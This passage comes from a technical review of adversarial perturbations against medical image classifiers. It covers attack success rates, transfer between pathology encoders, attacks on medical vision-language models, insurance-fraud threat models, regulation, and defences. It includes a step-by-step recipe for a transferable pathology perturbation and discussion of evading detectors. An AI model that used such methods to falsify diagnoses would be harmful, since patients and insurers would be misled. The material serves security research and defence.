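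In the insurance schemes, a check by the treating doctor doesn't help, because the doctor is the attacker. Only a reviewer at the insurance company could catch the false label, and the classifier was meant to replace that reviewer. The fifth premise is therefore strongest for financial fraud, provided that insurers let classifiers decide.

### A false "normal" and a false disease

A false "normal" is usually the more dangerous mistake for the patient. A false alarm leads to further tests, and a biopsy of a harmless mole will normally reveal the error, whereas a missed melanoma can grow until symptoms appear. Hirano and colleagues likewise contrast the mental stress of a false positive with the loss of early treatment after a false negative.

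But false alarms can do harm. The Florida dermatologist's patients had surgery they didn't need. A classifier that labels every retinal scan as urgent would also fill specialists' appointments with healthy people, delaying treatment for those who need it.

Attacks towards "normal" mostly failed on four retinal networks, so for those networks the evidence supports a threat of false urgent referrals much better than a threat of hidden disease.

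### Would the diagnoses give the attack away?

If an attacker applies a universal pattern to every image, people could notice the attack from the classifier's output without seeing the pattern. Inception V3 labels 12.2% of images as melanoma under the random control and 94.4% under the attack. At a clinic that photographs 20 skin lesions a day, with the same mix of lesions as the test set, the number of melanoma calls would rise from about 2 to about 19 a day.

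An alarm that goes off at ten or more melanoma calls in a day would almost certainly catch the attack on the first day. If calls are independent, a clinic that averages 2.4 melanoma calls out of 20 a day would get a false alarm only about once in 24,000 days.

Attacks towards the harmless class, moles, are the more dangerous kind. They are also harder to spot because moles are common. With moles as the target, the daily mole count rises from about 13 to about 19. An alarm set at 18 moles would go off on roughly 85% of the days under attack, but also about once every ten weeks when there is no attack.

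The attacker can avoid both alarms by adding the pattern to only one patient's image. This raises the day's expected number of melanoma calls by 0.8, well within the usual variation. The approach suits both the fraud schemes, where the dermatologist chooses which moles to submit, and an attack on a particular person. Counting labels does not detect it, although over months an insurer might notice that one doctor finds far more melanomas than others.

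This reply weakens the link between the threat and the headline figure. An attacker targeting a single image doesn't need a pattern that works on 94% of images. Image-specific perturbations are smaller and more reliable, so the universal pattern's only remaining advantage is convenience. The relevant figure also becomes the chance that this patient's label changes, rather than the overall rate. The minimum conversion rate of 94% is a reasonable estimate of that chance if the attacker wants a harmless lesion labelled melanoma. If the attacker wants to hide a melanoma, the overall success rate for moles is a much poorer guide, because most of the images used to calculate it are not melanomas.

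### Security and reliability

A classifier can be easy to attack and still be reliable in ordinary use, when nobody is choosing inputs to cause errors, so poor security doesn't imply poor reliability. Finlayson and colleagues stress that their adversarial noise has a near-zero probability of occurring by chance, and that such attacks don't show that the models are inherently inaccurate or unreliable.

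The random controls support this, but a control close to the baseline shows only that noise of that size leaves the total number of images in the target class nearly unchanged. Individual images could still move in and out of the class. In the controls for the non-targeted attacks, Hirano and colleagues counted the changed labels directly. Random noise changed 0.2% to 1.4% of retinal labels, 2.2% to 7.2% of X-ray labels and 4.9% to 16.7% of skin-lesion labels, depending on the network. The skin and X-ray figures come from noise twice as large as in the targeted attacks, so they overstate the effect at the smaller size. Random noise rarely changes the labels of retinal scans, but "rarely" is a generous description for skin lesions, even allowing for the larger noise.

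A targeted success rate of 95% therefore does not predict what share of diagnoses will go wrong by accident. Random noise is also a poor model of what goes wrong in clinics, where a new scanner, a blurred photograph or a population with different skin tones can shift a classifier's accuracy. Only tests under those conditions can measure the effect.

Some researchers see a closer link between the two kinds of error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that mistakes under random noise and adversarial examples come from the same source. For a linear classifier the relationship is exact. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per value makes the classifier mislabel an image with probability μ, the nearest mislabelled image is at the distance

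d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For μ = 1%, d is 2.33σ, however many pixels there are, although the noise itself gets longer as the image gets larger.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found that most images fell near the predicted line. In one ImageNet example, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle" at a distance of about 31 from the original image. The formula predicted an error at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. Training on noisy images also made networks harder to attack, and adversarial training made them more tolerant of noise. If networks that are easier to attack also make more errors in noise, an attack is evidence about reliability.

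The two views are compatible because a classifier that is vulnerable to a small attack can make errors under much heavier noise without making them under noise of the attack's own size. The X-ray in the linear example above is at a distance of 100 from the boundary. The random control for X-rays changes each value by about 2.7 levels, and at that strength the formula gives practically no chance of an error. To cause errors 1% of the time, the noise would need a standard deviation of 43 levels, enough to make the picture visibly grainy. Conversely, if the control mislabels an X-ray even 1% of the time, the formula implies that there is an error within a distance of about 6, less than a hundredth of the length the attack was allowed.

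Resistance to attack doesn't guarantee reliability either. In *CoRPA*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) changed the clinical findings in radiology reports, for example by leaving out a sign of disease, and used an image generator to make matching chest X-rays. They tested seven strong diagnostic networks, and those that withstood conventional attacks well did markedly worse on the generated X-rays. Part of the gap may come from the method, because an X-ray generated from a report that omits a finding may not show that finding. In that case, a classifier marked wrong for missing it is right.

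Adversarial examples show that a model has not learned that certain changes are irrelevant to the diagnosis, and Finlayson thought this should affect how far people trust the model in any safety-critical setting. This is a reason to test a classifier more widely, but it doesn't show how often the classifier will fail.

### What regulators ask for

US law has required medical device manufacturers to address cybersecurity since March 2023. An application to sell a device that contains software and can connect to the internet must include a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, a list of the software's components, and processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends that devices verify that nobody has modified incoming data in transit or in storage, which is the right check for an adversarial pattern added to an image on the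 network.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists "model evasion", in which someone crafts or modifies inputs to cause wrong classifications, among the threats specific to AI. It asks manufacturers to explain how their security measures address such threats. FDA guidance consists of recommendations, and a draft is not yet the agency's settled advice.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess. As of December 2026, the duty does not yet apply to these devices. The Act, passed in 2024, set a start date of 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as 2 August 2028. The EU's medical device rules, which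 have applied since 2021, already require manufacturers to take information security into account.

Article 15 also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". That phrase fits a hacker on the hospital network better than a dermatologist who submits altered photographs of their own patients, although the clause on adversarial inputs is not limited to third parties. Neither the FDA's documents nor Article 15 sets a maximum success rate for an attack or specifies the perturbation budget at which a manufacturer should measure that rate.

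## What an attacker needs: model access, images and transfer between models

In the 2021 experiments by Hirano and colleagues, the attacker had the diagnostic network's weights and the medical images used to train it. A real attacker may have neither, and may not know which network a hospital uses. Later experiments suggest that the medical images are the easiest of these to do without. The weights are much harder to replace, at least when the attack must produce a chosen diagnosis.

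### Getting the weights

Gradient methods need the weights. Searching from the classifier's scores alone takes millions of queries and often failed for harmless targets.

Hirano and colleagues think it is unrealistic for developers to keep the weights secret, because each hospital has few images and hospitals have to collaborate to train accurate networks. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto note that some developers publish their weights, as the COVID-Net team did, and that some institutions may share trained networks to avoid sharing patient data.

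These arguments fit research projects better than commercial products, whose makers have good reason not to publish their weights. But a company can build a private classifier on top of a public network, and an attacker can download the same network. For example, the seven pathology networks that Wang and colleagues attacked are all on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Ordinary photographs instead of medical images

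Privacy rules keep many medical images out of an attacker's reach. To test whether this offers some protection, Minagi and colleagues computed patterns from 100,000 ImageNet photographs in 2022. They attacked the Inception V3, ResNet50 and VGG16 networks from the 2021 study with the same iterative method, making one pass over the photographs. For the retinal and X-ray networks, they first converted the photographs to greyscale.

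The budget was a Euclidean norm ratio of 4% for skin lesions and X-rays, twice the 2021 figure. For retinal scans it was 8% of the maximum norm, or about 20 levels per value. The table gives the targeted success rates in per cent, with random controls in brackets:

| Network | Skin: mole | Retina: normal | X-ray: normal | Skin: melanoma | Retina: abnormal vessels | X-ray: pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
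| Inception V3 | 98.8 (64.1) | 98.2 (27.6) | 97.6 (55.7) | 97.1 (14.5) | 99.2 (26.5) | 60.0 (45.0) |
| ResNet50 | 96.2 (70.2) | 99.7 (29.3) | 100 (54.4) | 96.0 (11.8) | 35.5 (26.1) | 75.3 (46.1) |
| VGG16 | 86.6 (73.3) | 92.3 (26.5) | 95.7 (54.8) | 10.5 (8.8) | 98.3 (25.4) | 72.3 (44.1) |

Patterns computed from medical images had success rates of 97.1% to 99.9% in all 18 cases. Patterns computed from photographs did about as well in most cases. For melanoma on Inception V3, both reached 97.1%. The photograph-based patterns had a minimum conversion rate of at least 87% in 12 of the 18 cases.

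The other six cases look much weaker when compared with the random-noise controls. For pneumonia on Inception V3, the attack's success rate was 60.0%, but random noise reached 45.0%, so the attack may have converted as few as 27% of the X-rays that noise left outside the target class. For moles on VGG16, the success rate was 86.6% and the corresponding minimum was 50%. For melanoma on VGG16, the attack put only about 50 more of the 3,015 images in the target class than noise did.

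The paper's table shows that this melanoma failure was on VGG16. The text attributes it to ResNet50, but also lists ResNet50 among the successes. Other melanoma attacks of this size did work on VGG16. A pattern computed from skin images reached 97.6%, and the black-box search reached 79.0%.

Minagi and colleagues attribute the weak pneumonia results to how the networks classify ordinary photographs. The X-ray networks label about 80% of these photographs as pneumonia, and the iterative method skips images already in the target class, so most of the photographs contribute little to a pneumonia pattern. An attacker might get better results by collecting more photographs that the network labels as normal. The team gives the same explanation for attacks towards the normal retina, which it describes as weak, but those attacks succeeded at least 92% of the time on all three networks.

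The choice of photographs made little difference. Patterns computed from Open Images, another public collection, had success rates within five percentage points of the ImageNet ones in 17 of the 18 cases. The exception was abnormal vessels on ResNet50, at 48.3% against 35.5%.

The larger budget also helps explain why the 2021 gradient attack towards the normal retina mostly failed on VGG16. With changes of up to 20 levels, a pattern computed from retinal scans reached 98.6%. The black-box search had the same limit but did no better than noise, so it failed to find a strong pattern that existed within that limit.

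This was still a white-box attack, because Minagi and colleagues used the weights of the fine-tuned medical networks. Their results show that keeping medical images private offers little protection once an attacker has those weights, but not that an attacker can succeed with only photographs and the original ImageNet network.

### Networks trained from scratch

Minagi and colleagues expected photographs to work because large pretrained networks change little during fine-tuning, so a medical network might still respond to photographs much as the original network did. To test this, they trained three Inception V3 networks on medical images alone, starting from random weights and making 300 passes through the data instead of 50.

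They then computed non-targeted patterns for these networks with budgets twice as large as before: a Euclidean norm ratio of 8% for skin lesions and X-rays, and 16% of the maximum norm for retinal scans, or about 40 levels. The fooling rates, in per cent, were:

| Pattern | Skin lesions | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed from medical images | 92.7 | 74.5 | 45.9 |
| Computed from ImageNet photographs | 50.0 | 75.3 | 22.2 |
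| Random control | 7.3 | 9.9 | 0.4 |

The skin results best support the team's explanation. Photographs gave a fooling rate of about 80% on the pretrained network, but only 50% on the new one, even with twice the budget. But on retinal scans, photographs worked as well as medical images, so pretraining can't be the only reason they work.

The X-ray results are harder to interpret. The rate fell for both photographs, from about 50% to 22.2%, and medical images, from 81.7% to 45.9%. With two balanced classes, 45.9% could mean that the pattern moved nearly every image into a single class, which might still be a very effective attack.

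The team used only one network per task and did not try targeted patterns on these networks. It is therefore unknown whether an attacker can still use photographs to produce a chosen diagnosis on a network trained from scratch.

Training from scratch may also reduce accuracy on some tasks. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues found in *Transfusion* (2019) that pretraining on photographs brought little benefit in two large medical imaging tasks. The retinal and X-ray networks trained from scratch were likewise about as accurate as the pretrained ones. But accuracy on skin lesions fell from 87.7% to 79.2%, which would be a large loss for partial protection.

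### Targeted patterns did not transfer between architectures

An attacker who can't get the weights of the hospital's network might compute a pattern on another network and hope that it transfers. Hirano and colleagues tried this in 2021 with targeted patterns computed on Inception V3. On the other architectures, success rates fell to about the baselines. For melanoma, the rate was about 10%, compared with 94.4% on Inception V3.

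Non-targeted patterns transferred slightly better. On the other networks, patterns computed on Inception V3 changed an average of about 45% of skin-lesion labels, 10% of X-ray labels and 2% of retinal labels. The skin result is clearly above the random controls of 5% to 17%, but the other two are close to the effect of random noise.

All of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the same medical images, so shared training data was not enough to make the targeted patterns transfer.

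Hirano and colleagues suggest that patterns may transfer better between models when the images are in colour and there are more classes. The skin results fit this idea, but these two factors can't be the whole explanation, because the "sea lion" pattern of Zhang and colleagues, computed for colour photographs in 1,000 classes, had a success rate of at most 1.7% on networks from other families.

However, the medical patterns were small, and the team did nothing to make them transfer. In 2025, Xu and colleagues used a larger pattern and designed it to transfer. Their "hen" pattern had an average success rate of 67.1% across 23 ImageNet networks. The 2021 result shows that ordinary targeted patterns don't transfer between these medical networks, but a larger one designed to transfer might.

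Transfer can also fail when each image gets its own perturbation. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* describes a non-targeted attack on classifiers of malaria microscopy images. Perturbations computed on MobileNetV3, a convolutional network, cut its accuracy to zero, but a Swin transformer still classified 82% of the images correctly when the perturbations were more than three times as large.

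### A non-targeted pattern that transferred between pathology models

The strongest evidence of transfer between medical models comes from the 2025 pathology study. The models it attacked are encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers called features. A small classifier then uses the features to name the tissue. Wang and colleagues attacked the features directly, without using the small classifier. The journal version sets out the method, which works as follows:

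1. Start with a pattern of zeros.
2. Take five tissue images and add the pattern to them, but use only a random half or so of its 256 square tiles.
3. Pass the original and perturbed images through the encoder, and compare their features by cosine similarity, which is high when two lists of numbers point in similar directions.
4. Change the pattern to reduce the similarity. When computing the gradient, ignore the part that passes through the encoder's attention mechanism, which relates different patches of the image to each other.
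5. Cut every value back to the range from −20 to 20 levels, and repeat with the next five images.

Ten passes over 900 images took about 13 minutes on one computer. Using random tiles and ignoring attention keeps the pattern from depending too closely on one encoder. Without these measures, the attack became stronger on the encoder used to compute it but weaker on the others.

The main pattern, computed on the encoder UNI2-h, cut that model's accuracy to 12.27%. It also reduced accuracy from 97.23% to 25.52% on Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% on Prov-Gigapath, although computing it required no access to either model. Random noise within the same 20-level limit had a negligible effect, so the size of the changes alone probably does not explain the drops of 48 to 85 percentage points.

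In the 2026 journal version, Wang and colleagues added tests on two convolutional pathology networks, KimiaNet and CSCO. The pattern computed on UNI2-h, a transformer, transferred to both. On a collection of lung and colon tissue images, it cut KimiaNet's accuracy from 92.75% to 46.89% and CSCO's from 83.14% to 20.01%.

The team offers two reasons for the transfer. Under magnification, the pattern has dark shapes like cell nuclei, which all pathology models need to recognise. It also has a visible grid that matches the patches into which vision transformers divide an image. The nuclei are the more convincing explanation, because the pattern also transfers to KimiaNet and CSCO, which don't divide images that way. But the team did not test how much of the effect comes from the shapes alone, which would require a random pattern of nucleus-like shapes.

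An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a hospital uses can also compute the pattern on several at once. Wang and colleagues did this by switching encoders every eight steps. Using more encoders spread the damage more evenly across models the attacker had not used, but reduced the damage to each encoder used.

These results are consistent with the 2021 finding about targeted patterns, because the pathology attack was non-targeted and succeeded whenever it changed the features enough to produce any wrong answer. A targeted pattern has to change the features in a direction that the hospital's model associates with one particular class, and two models can represent that class differently. In fact, the distribution of the pathology pattern's wrong answers across classes differed between models.

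The pathology results therefore show that an outsider could make a diagnostic tool unreliable without access to its weights. They don't show that the outsider could hide a tumour, because we can't tell from a drop in accuracy to 25% how many tumour images the tool labelled "normal". Staff would also probably notice if a tool suddenly got three out of four answers wrong.

### Attacks on medical models that use language

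Some newer medical models combine an image encoder with a language model to answer questions in words, and Wang and colleagues tested their approach on two of these. CONCH is a pathology model trained on images and text. The pattern from UNI2-h reduced the accuracy of a tissue classifier built on CONCH from 95.6% to 78.9%. When CONCH instead matched images to written class names, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 69.8%.

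The other model, SlideChat, answers questions about whole tissue slides and uses CONCH as its image encoder. A pattern computed on CONCH reduced SlideChat's overall accuracy only from 54.2% to 49.1%. Accuracy fell more, from 79.3% to 60.6%, on the question of whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors. Both patterns were non-targeted. The effects were much smaller than on the tissue classifiers built on UNI2-h and Virchow2.

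Other recent attacks on medical models compute a new perturbation for each image:

- *When Background Matters* (2026) describes an attack that changes only the parts of an image outside the diagnostic region, and aims for a wrong but plausible diagnosis.
- *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4.1 had to choose among four diagnoses for a chest X-ray. It chose lung opacity for the original and COVID-19 for the altered version, with high confidence both times.
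- *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) reports accuracy drops of up to 20% under the one-step gradient attack, at the largest of three perturbation sizes.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* comes closest to showing an attack that produces a chosen diagnosis, but its single X-ray example can't establish a success rate. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) lists universal perturbations as future work. None of these studies tests whether one fixed pattern can make a medical foundation model or vision-language model give a chosen diagnosis.

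Results on general models suggest that steering a medical model to a chosen answer could be difficult when it answers in free text. In Liu and Lao's experiments, universal noise often changed the answers but almost never produced the chosen content. A medical model that chooses from a short list of diagnoses would probably be easier to steer, since the attacker would only have to change which option it picks.

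### How shared pretrained models help an attacker

Training a large encoder is expensive, so many developers download a public one and train a small classifier on top. If the developer leaves the encoder unchanged, an attacker can download the same one and have white-box access to most of the system without knowing anything about the final classifier.

Access to a public encoder can be enough for a non-targeted attack. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) describes the usual assumption that attackers obtain a public encoder, know little about the tasks others use it for, and try to cause any wrong answer. The pathology attack works this way because its only aim is to change the features.

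A targeted attack also needs to know which features lead to the chosen label. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, get this from a single example image t of the target class. If E is the encoder, the attack looks for a perturbation v such that

E(x + v) ≈ E(t).

The final classifier receives only the features, so it gives both images the same label if their feature lists are close enough. In medicine, an attacker could use a published photograph of a melanoma as t without seeing the hospital's classifier.

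Lei and colleagues tested this on animals and everyday objects. Their main method uses a generator to make a separate perturbation for each image, but they also tried one fixed pattern for all images. They used seven encoders and three collections with ten classes each. The table shows the average targeted success rates in per cent. The last column gives the accuracy that remains when every image receives the target label, which is the target class's share of the images:

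| Test images | Fixed pattern | Separate perturbations | Target class's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 99.98 | 10.2 |
| STL-10 | 76.1 | 99.9 | 10.0 |
| Animals-10 | 9.1 | 99.97 | 6.5 |

The fixed pattern's success rate varied widely. On STL-10, it was 99.9% with one encoder and 0.2% with another. In nine of the 21 combinations of encoder and dataset, it was below 4%. That is well under the target class's share of the images, so the classifiers must have mislabeled most images that belonged to the class.

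Lei and colleagues go too far in concluding that a targeted attack needs a separate perturbation for each image, given the success rates of fixed patterns on medical networks and the 67.1% average of Xu and colleagues. They tested a fixed pattern as a comparison for their own method, and a better search might find a much more effective one. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that a public encoder makes targeted universal attacks easy.

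Developers can also fine-tune the whole encoder, as Hirano and colleagues did with their medical networks. The attacker's copy then only approximates the developer's encoder. Lei and colleagues tested their separate perturbations on six encoders after fine-tuning. The average success rate stayed above 99% for five and was 84% for the sixth.

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied the question on a larger scale, again with a separate perturbation for each image. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 public encoders and compared about 20,000 pairs of attacked and substitute models. An attacker with only the public encoder did about as well as or better than one who knew every detail of the classifier's training but didn't have its weights.

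They also found that full fine-tuning made attacks from substitute classifiers much less effective, while attacks on the public encoder still worked well. They claim that the encoder attack beats a strong black-box method, but this is less impressive because they allowed that method only ten queries per image. All four datasets contained ordinary photographs, so the results may not carry over to X-rays or tissue images.

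Shared encoders also make it easier to guess which model a hospital uses. If most developers in a field choose from a handful of public encoders, an attacker can compute a pattern for each in advance. At 13 minutes per pattern, all seven pathology encoders would take about an hour and a half. To choose the right pattern, the attacker would still need some information about the hospital's system, or a chance to try several patterns and see the results.

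Minagi and colleagues suggest that attackers might estimate a medical network's weights from its pretrained version. A direct test for the convolutional networks of 2021, which they did not run, would be to compute a targeted pattern from the public ImageNet version of Inception V3, using a few published X-rays to define the target class, and then add it to X-rays classified by the fine-tuned network. A high success rate compared with random noise would show that an attacker could choose the diagnosis without the hospital's weights or images.

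## How far defences lower the success rate

A defence against a targeted universal perturbation works if the success rate of a newly computed attack falls to the baseline and accuracy on clean images does not fall. The baseline is the share of images that the classifier assigns to the target class without an attack. The success rate should not fall to zero. If the target class is "pneumonia", for example, a classifier that never outputs it misses every patient who has the disease. The attack has to be new because a network can learn to ignore a perturbation it has seen in training, and an attacker can then compute another.

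In the weakest test of a defence, the attacker reuses patterns computed on the original network. In a stronger test, they compute new patterns using the defended network's weights. In the strongest, they also redesign the attack to get around the defence.

### Retraining the medical networks

Adversarial retraining means training an existing network further on perturbed images with their correct labels. Hirano and colleagues tried it in 2021 on the Inception V3 network for each diagnostic task:

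1. Compute ten patterns against the network from the training images.
2. Leave a random half of the training images unchanged. Add one of the ten patterns, picked at random, to each of the others.
3. Train the network on this mixed set for five more passes.
4. Compute a new pattern against the retrained network.
5. Measure the new pattern's success on the test images.

They went through these steps five times. Accuracy on clean test images didn't suffer. The table shows the attack rates in per cent. The last column gives the baseline for targeted attacks and, for non-targeted ones, the fooling rate of random noise on the original network:

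| Attack | Before | After five rounds | Baseline or random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, towards melanoma | about 95 | about 30 | about 10 |
| Retina, towards abnormal vessels | about 95 | about 25 | about 25 |
| X-ray, towards pneumonia | about 95 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Skin, non-targeted | 92.2 | 82.1 | 14.1 |
| Retina, non-targeted | 70.2 | 13.1 | 1.0 |
| X-ray, non-targeted | 81.7 | 46.7 | 2.4 |

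Two of the three targeted attacks met the standard. The melanoma attack still converted at least 22% of the available images, and the network labelled about 30% of the moles (roughly 600 of 2,016) as melanoma. Hirano and colleagues conclude in their abstract that retraining made the networks more robust "in only very few cases", which is harsher than their targeted results suggest.

The non-targeted results are worse than they look. Retraining lowered the fooling rate on X-rays from 81.7% to 46.7%, but the retrained network labelled most of the perturbed X-rays as normal. With two classes of equal size, assigning every image to one class changes only about half the labels, so an attacker could hide nearly every case of pneumonia and still get a fooling rate of only about 46.7%.

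On skin images, the class that received most of the perturbed images changed from early squamous carcinoma after the third round to benign keratosis after the fourth and melanoma after the fifth. Each round may have protected against one direction of perturbation but not the others. The retinal network did much better, but it still labelled about 40% of normal scans as diabetic swelling, which accounts for roughly 10 of the remaining 13.1 percentage points.

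Hirano and colleagues tested retraining against targeted attacks only where the target was a serious finding. They did not test whether it stops attacks that hide disease by pushing the classifier towards "mole", "normal retina" or "normal X-ray". The non-targeted X-ray result is a reason to doubt that it would, although the pattern in that test was twice as large as the targeted ones.

### Was the new attack strong enough?

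Hirano and colleagues computed each new pattern with the same iterative algorithm and don't mention trying another. The algorithm keeps a step only if that step alone moves an image into the target class. If retraining pushes every image slightly more than one step away from the boundary, the algorithm discards every step and the pattern stays at zero. The measured success rate then equals the baseline, as it would for a perfectly robust network.

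The two-pixel example shows how this could happen. Each step raised an image's score by 10, and the whole budget allowed a rise of 15. If every "normal" image had started at −12, no single step would have reached "pneumonia" and the search would have failed, although a pattern within the budget could have moved all of them. The melanoma search clearly didn't stall in this way, but the other two could have. Checking the size of the final patterns would help show whether they did, as would running an attack that averages the gradient over many images.

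Gradient-based attacks can be much stronger than the original 2016 algorithm. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) gave each method ten passes over the same 5,000 ImageNet images. The older algorithm reduced VGG-16's accuracy from 70.9% to 36.0%, and the gradient method reduced it to 22.5%. The fall to the baseline in the 2021 experiment is therefore good evidence that the defence works against one algorithm, but not that it would stop a determined attacker.

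The retraining procedure comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who had less success with it. They retrained VGG-F on ImageNet with ten precomputed patterns, scaling each pattern to the smallest strength that fooled the network on the given image. The fooling rate of a new pattern fell from 93.7% to 76.2% after the first round, rose to 80.0% after the second, and never fell below 76.2% in later rounds.

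*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) attributes such small gains to the fixed pool of patterns. In ordinary adversarial training, the attack changes as the network learns, but with ten fixed patterns, the network can learn to ignore those ten and remain vulnerable to others. The fixed pool doesn't explain why the same procedure did so much better on retinal scans. The small number of classes may have helped, since it leaves an attacker fewer directions to try.

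### Democratic Training

Democratic Training, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025, avoids computing universal patterns altogether. It relies on the low entropy that such patterns cause in a network's deep layers. To calculate the entropy, Sun and colleagues rescale a layer's activities into positive shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1, and compute

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

With four equally active neurons, H is 1.39. If one neuron has 97% of the activity and the others 1% each, H is only 0.17.

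The defence changes a clean image in small steps, within the perturbation budget, to lower the entropy of one deep layer. It then trains the network to label both the altered image and the clean original correctly. To do this, the network has to rely on many features instead of a few dominant ones. The method needs at most 5% of the training images and no knowledge of the attacker's target, and it took 19 minutes per network on average.

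Sun and colleagues tested seven convolutional networks on photographs, satellite images and pictures of sign language, but no medical images. The average targeted success rate fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points. However, these were old patterns, computed before the defence. An appendix reports what happened when the attacker computed new ones on six of the repaired networks. The rates are in per cent:

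| Network and images | Before the defence | Old patterns, after | New patterns, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 71.4 | 0.2 | 11.5 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 70.1 | 7.7 | 28.8 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 58.4 | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| MobileNet, sign language | 99.7 | 0.4 | 17.4 |
| ShuffleNetV2, everyday objects | 84.2 | 1.8 | 40.9 |
| ResNet50, satellite images | 78.4 | 4.8 | 36.9 |

The new patterns averaged 23.6%, about nine times the rate of the old ones on the same networks. Sun and colleagues call this very low, but the rate without an attack should be around 1% or less, because they leave out images that belong to the target class. Democratic Training makes attacks much harder, but by the standard above it does not stop them.

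Even 23.6% may be too low. On the repaired ImageNet ResNet50, the attack in the table reached 11.5%, but a different gradient attack, which had been weaker on the original network, reached 16.5%. The best attack on an undefended network is therefore not always the best one on a defended network. Sun and colleagues don't report rerunning the attack with the highest average in their five-method comparison.

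The tests also included an attacker who knows how the defence works and designs patterns that keep the entropy high. On the original ResNet50, one such pattern had a success rate of 75.9%, and its entropy of 7.07 was almost the same as that of clean images (7.1). Universal patterns commonly lower the entropy, but an attack can succeed without doing so.

On the repaired network, these patterns succeeded at most 0.1% of the time. This is only partly reassuring, because the attacker seems to have computed them on the original network. The ordinary attack, with no entropy term, also succeeded 0.1% of the time in these results, whereas a newly computed pattern achieved 11.5%. The obvious next test would use both the repaired weights and an attack designed around the defence.

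Sun and colleagues compared several other defences on the six networks, probably also with old patterns:

| Defence | Average targeted success rate | Change in clean accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Training | 2.6% | −2.2 |
| Retraining on ten precomputed patterns | 22.3% | 0.0 |
| Retraining on image-specific attacks towards the same target | 16.7% | −10.4 |
| TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training | 2.2% | −11.0 |
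| Extra layers that repair damaged features | 1.1% | −2.2 |
| DensePure, which removes noise before classification | 1.0% | −12.1 |

Retraining on ten precomputed patterns is close to what Hirano and colleagues did. Accuracy again did not fall, but the attack's success rate remained substantial, even though the defender had the advantage of knowing the attacker's target.

### Training against a changing pattern

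Another approach is to keep updating the universal pattern while the network trains. Shafahi and colleagues set this up as a contest over the average loss L for the correct labels, with network weights w and pattern v:

minimise over w the maximum of L(w, v) over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ξ.

Solving the inner problem from scratch at every step would be very slow. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, generate new patterns during training, which takes about 20 times as much computation as normal training, according to the 2021 survey. Shafahi and colleagues instead keep one pattern throughout, which only doubles the training time. For each batch of images, they update the weights to lower the loss and then move the pattern one step to raise it.

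They then attacked the finished networks with newly computed non-targeted patterns. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 levels per pixel value, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under a new universal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Against strong image-specific attacks | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Against a changing universal pattern | 93.5% | 91.8% |

Shafahi and colleagues' result is the best here against a newly computed attack. Only 8.2% of images were misclassified, so the pattern can't have pushed more than 8.2% into any one wrong class. A pattern computed to target one class might push somewhat more images into it, but they tested only non-targeted attacks.

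Clean accuracy fell further on ImageNet. With a limit of 10 levels, AlexNet's accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% to 42.0%, but its clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. Benz, Zhang and colleagues later found in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) that a single pattern doesn't affect all classes equally. Using a separate pattern for each class improved both clean accuracy and robustness.

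Defending a network against universal patterns does not protect it from image-specific ones. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked each CIFAR-10 image separately, the defended network's accuracy fell to 17.2%.

None of these experiments used diagnostic images. Balli and colleagues trained their CT network on new attacks generated during training, but those attacks were image-specific. Accuracy is also a concern in medicine, and *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) notes that adversarial training usually reduces it on clean images.

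### Detecting or removing the pattern

A hospital could instead leave the classifier unchanged and check or clean each image first. Unlike counting the classifier's daily outputs, this could catch an attack on a single patient. The earliest defence designed for universal patterns, described in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Akhtar, Liu and Mian, 2017), uses a second network trained to remove the pattern before the image reaches the classifier. A detector then uses what that network removed to classify the image as attacked or clean.

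An attacker who knows about the cleaning network can include it in the gradient computation and search for a pattern that still fools the classifier after cleaning. Shafahi and colleagues point out that informed attackers have easily beaten this type of defence, at least with image-specific perturbations.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026) presents the most recent medical detector, for radiology images. The detector disturbs each image slightly and compares the classifier's predictions before and after. Its authors report unusually high detection rates against white-box attacks and say they could not construct an attack that evades the detector. This is useful evidence, but its strength depends on how hard they tried, and it does not justify their conclusion that hospitals could use neural networks "without fear of data falsification".

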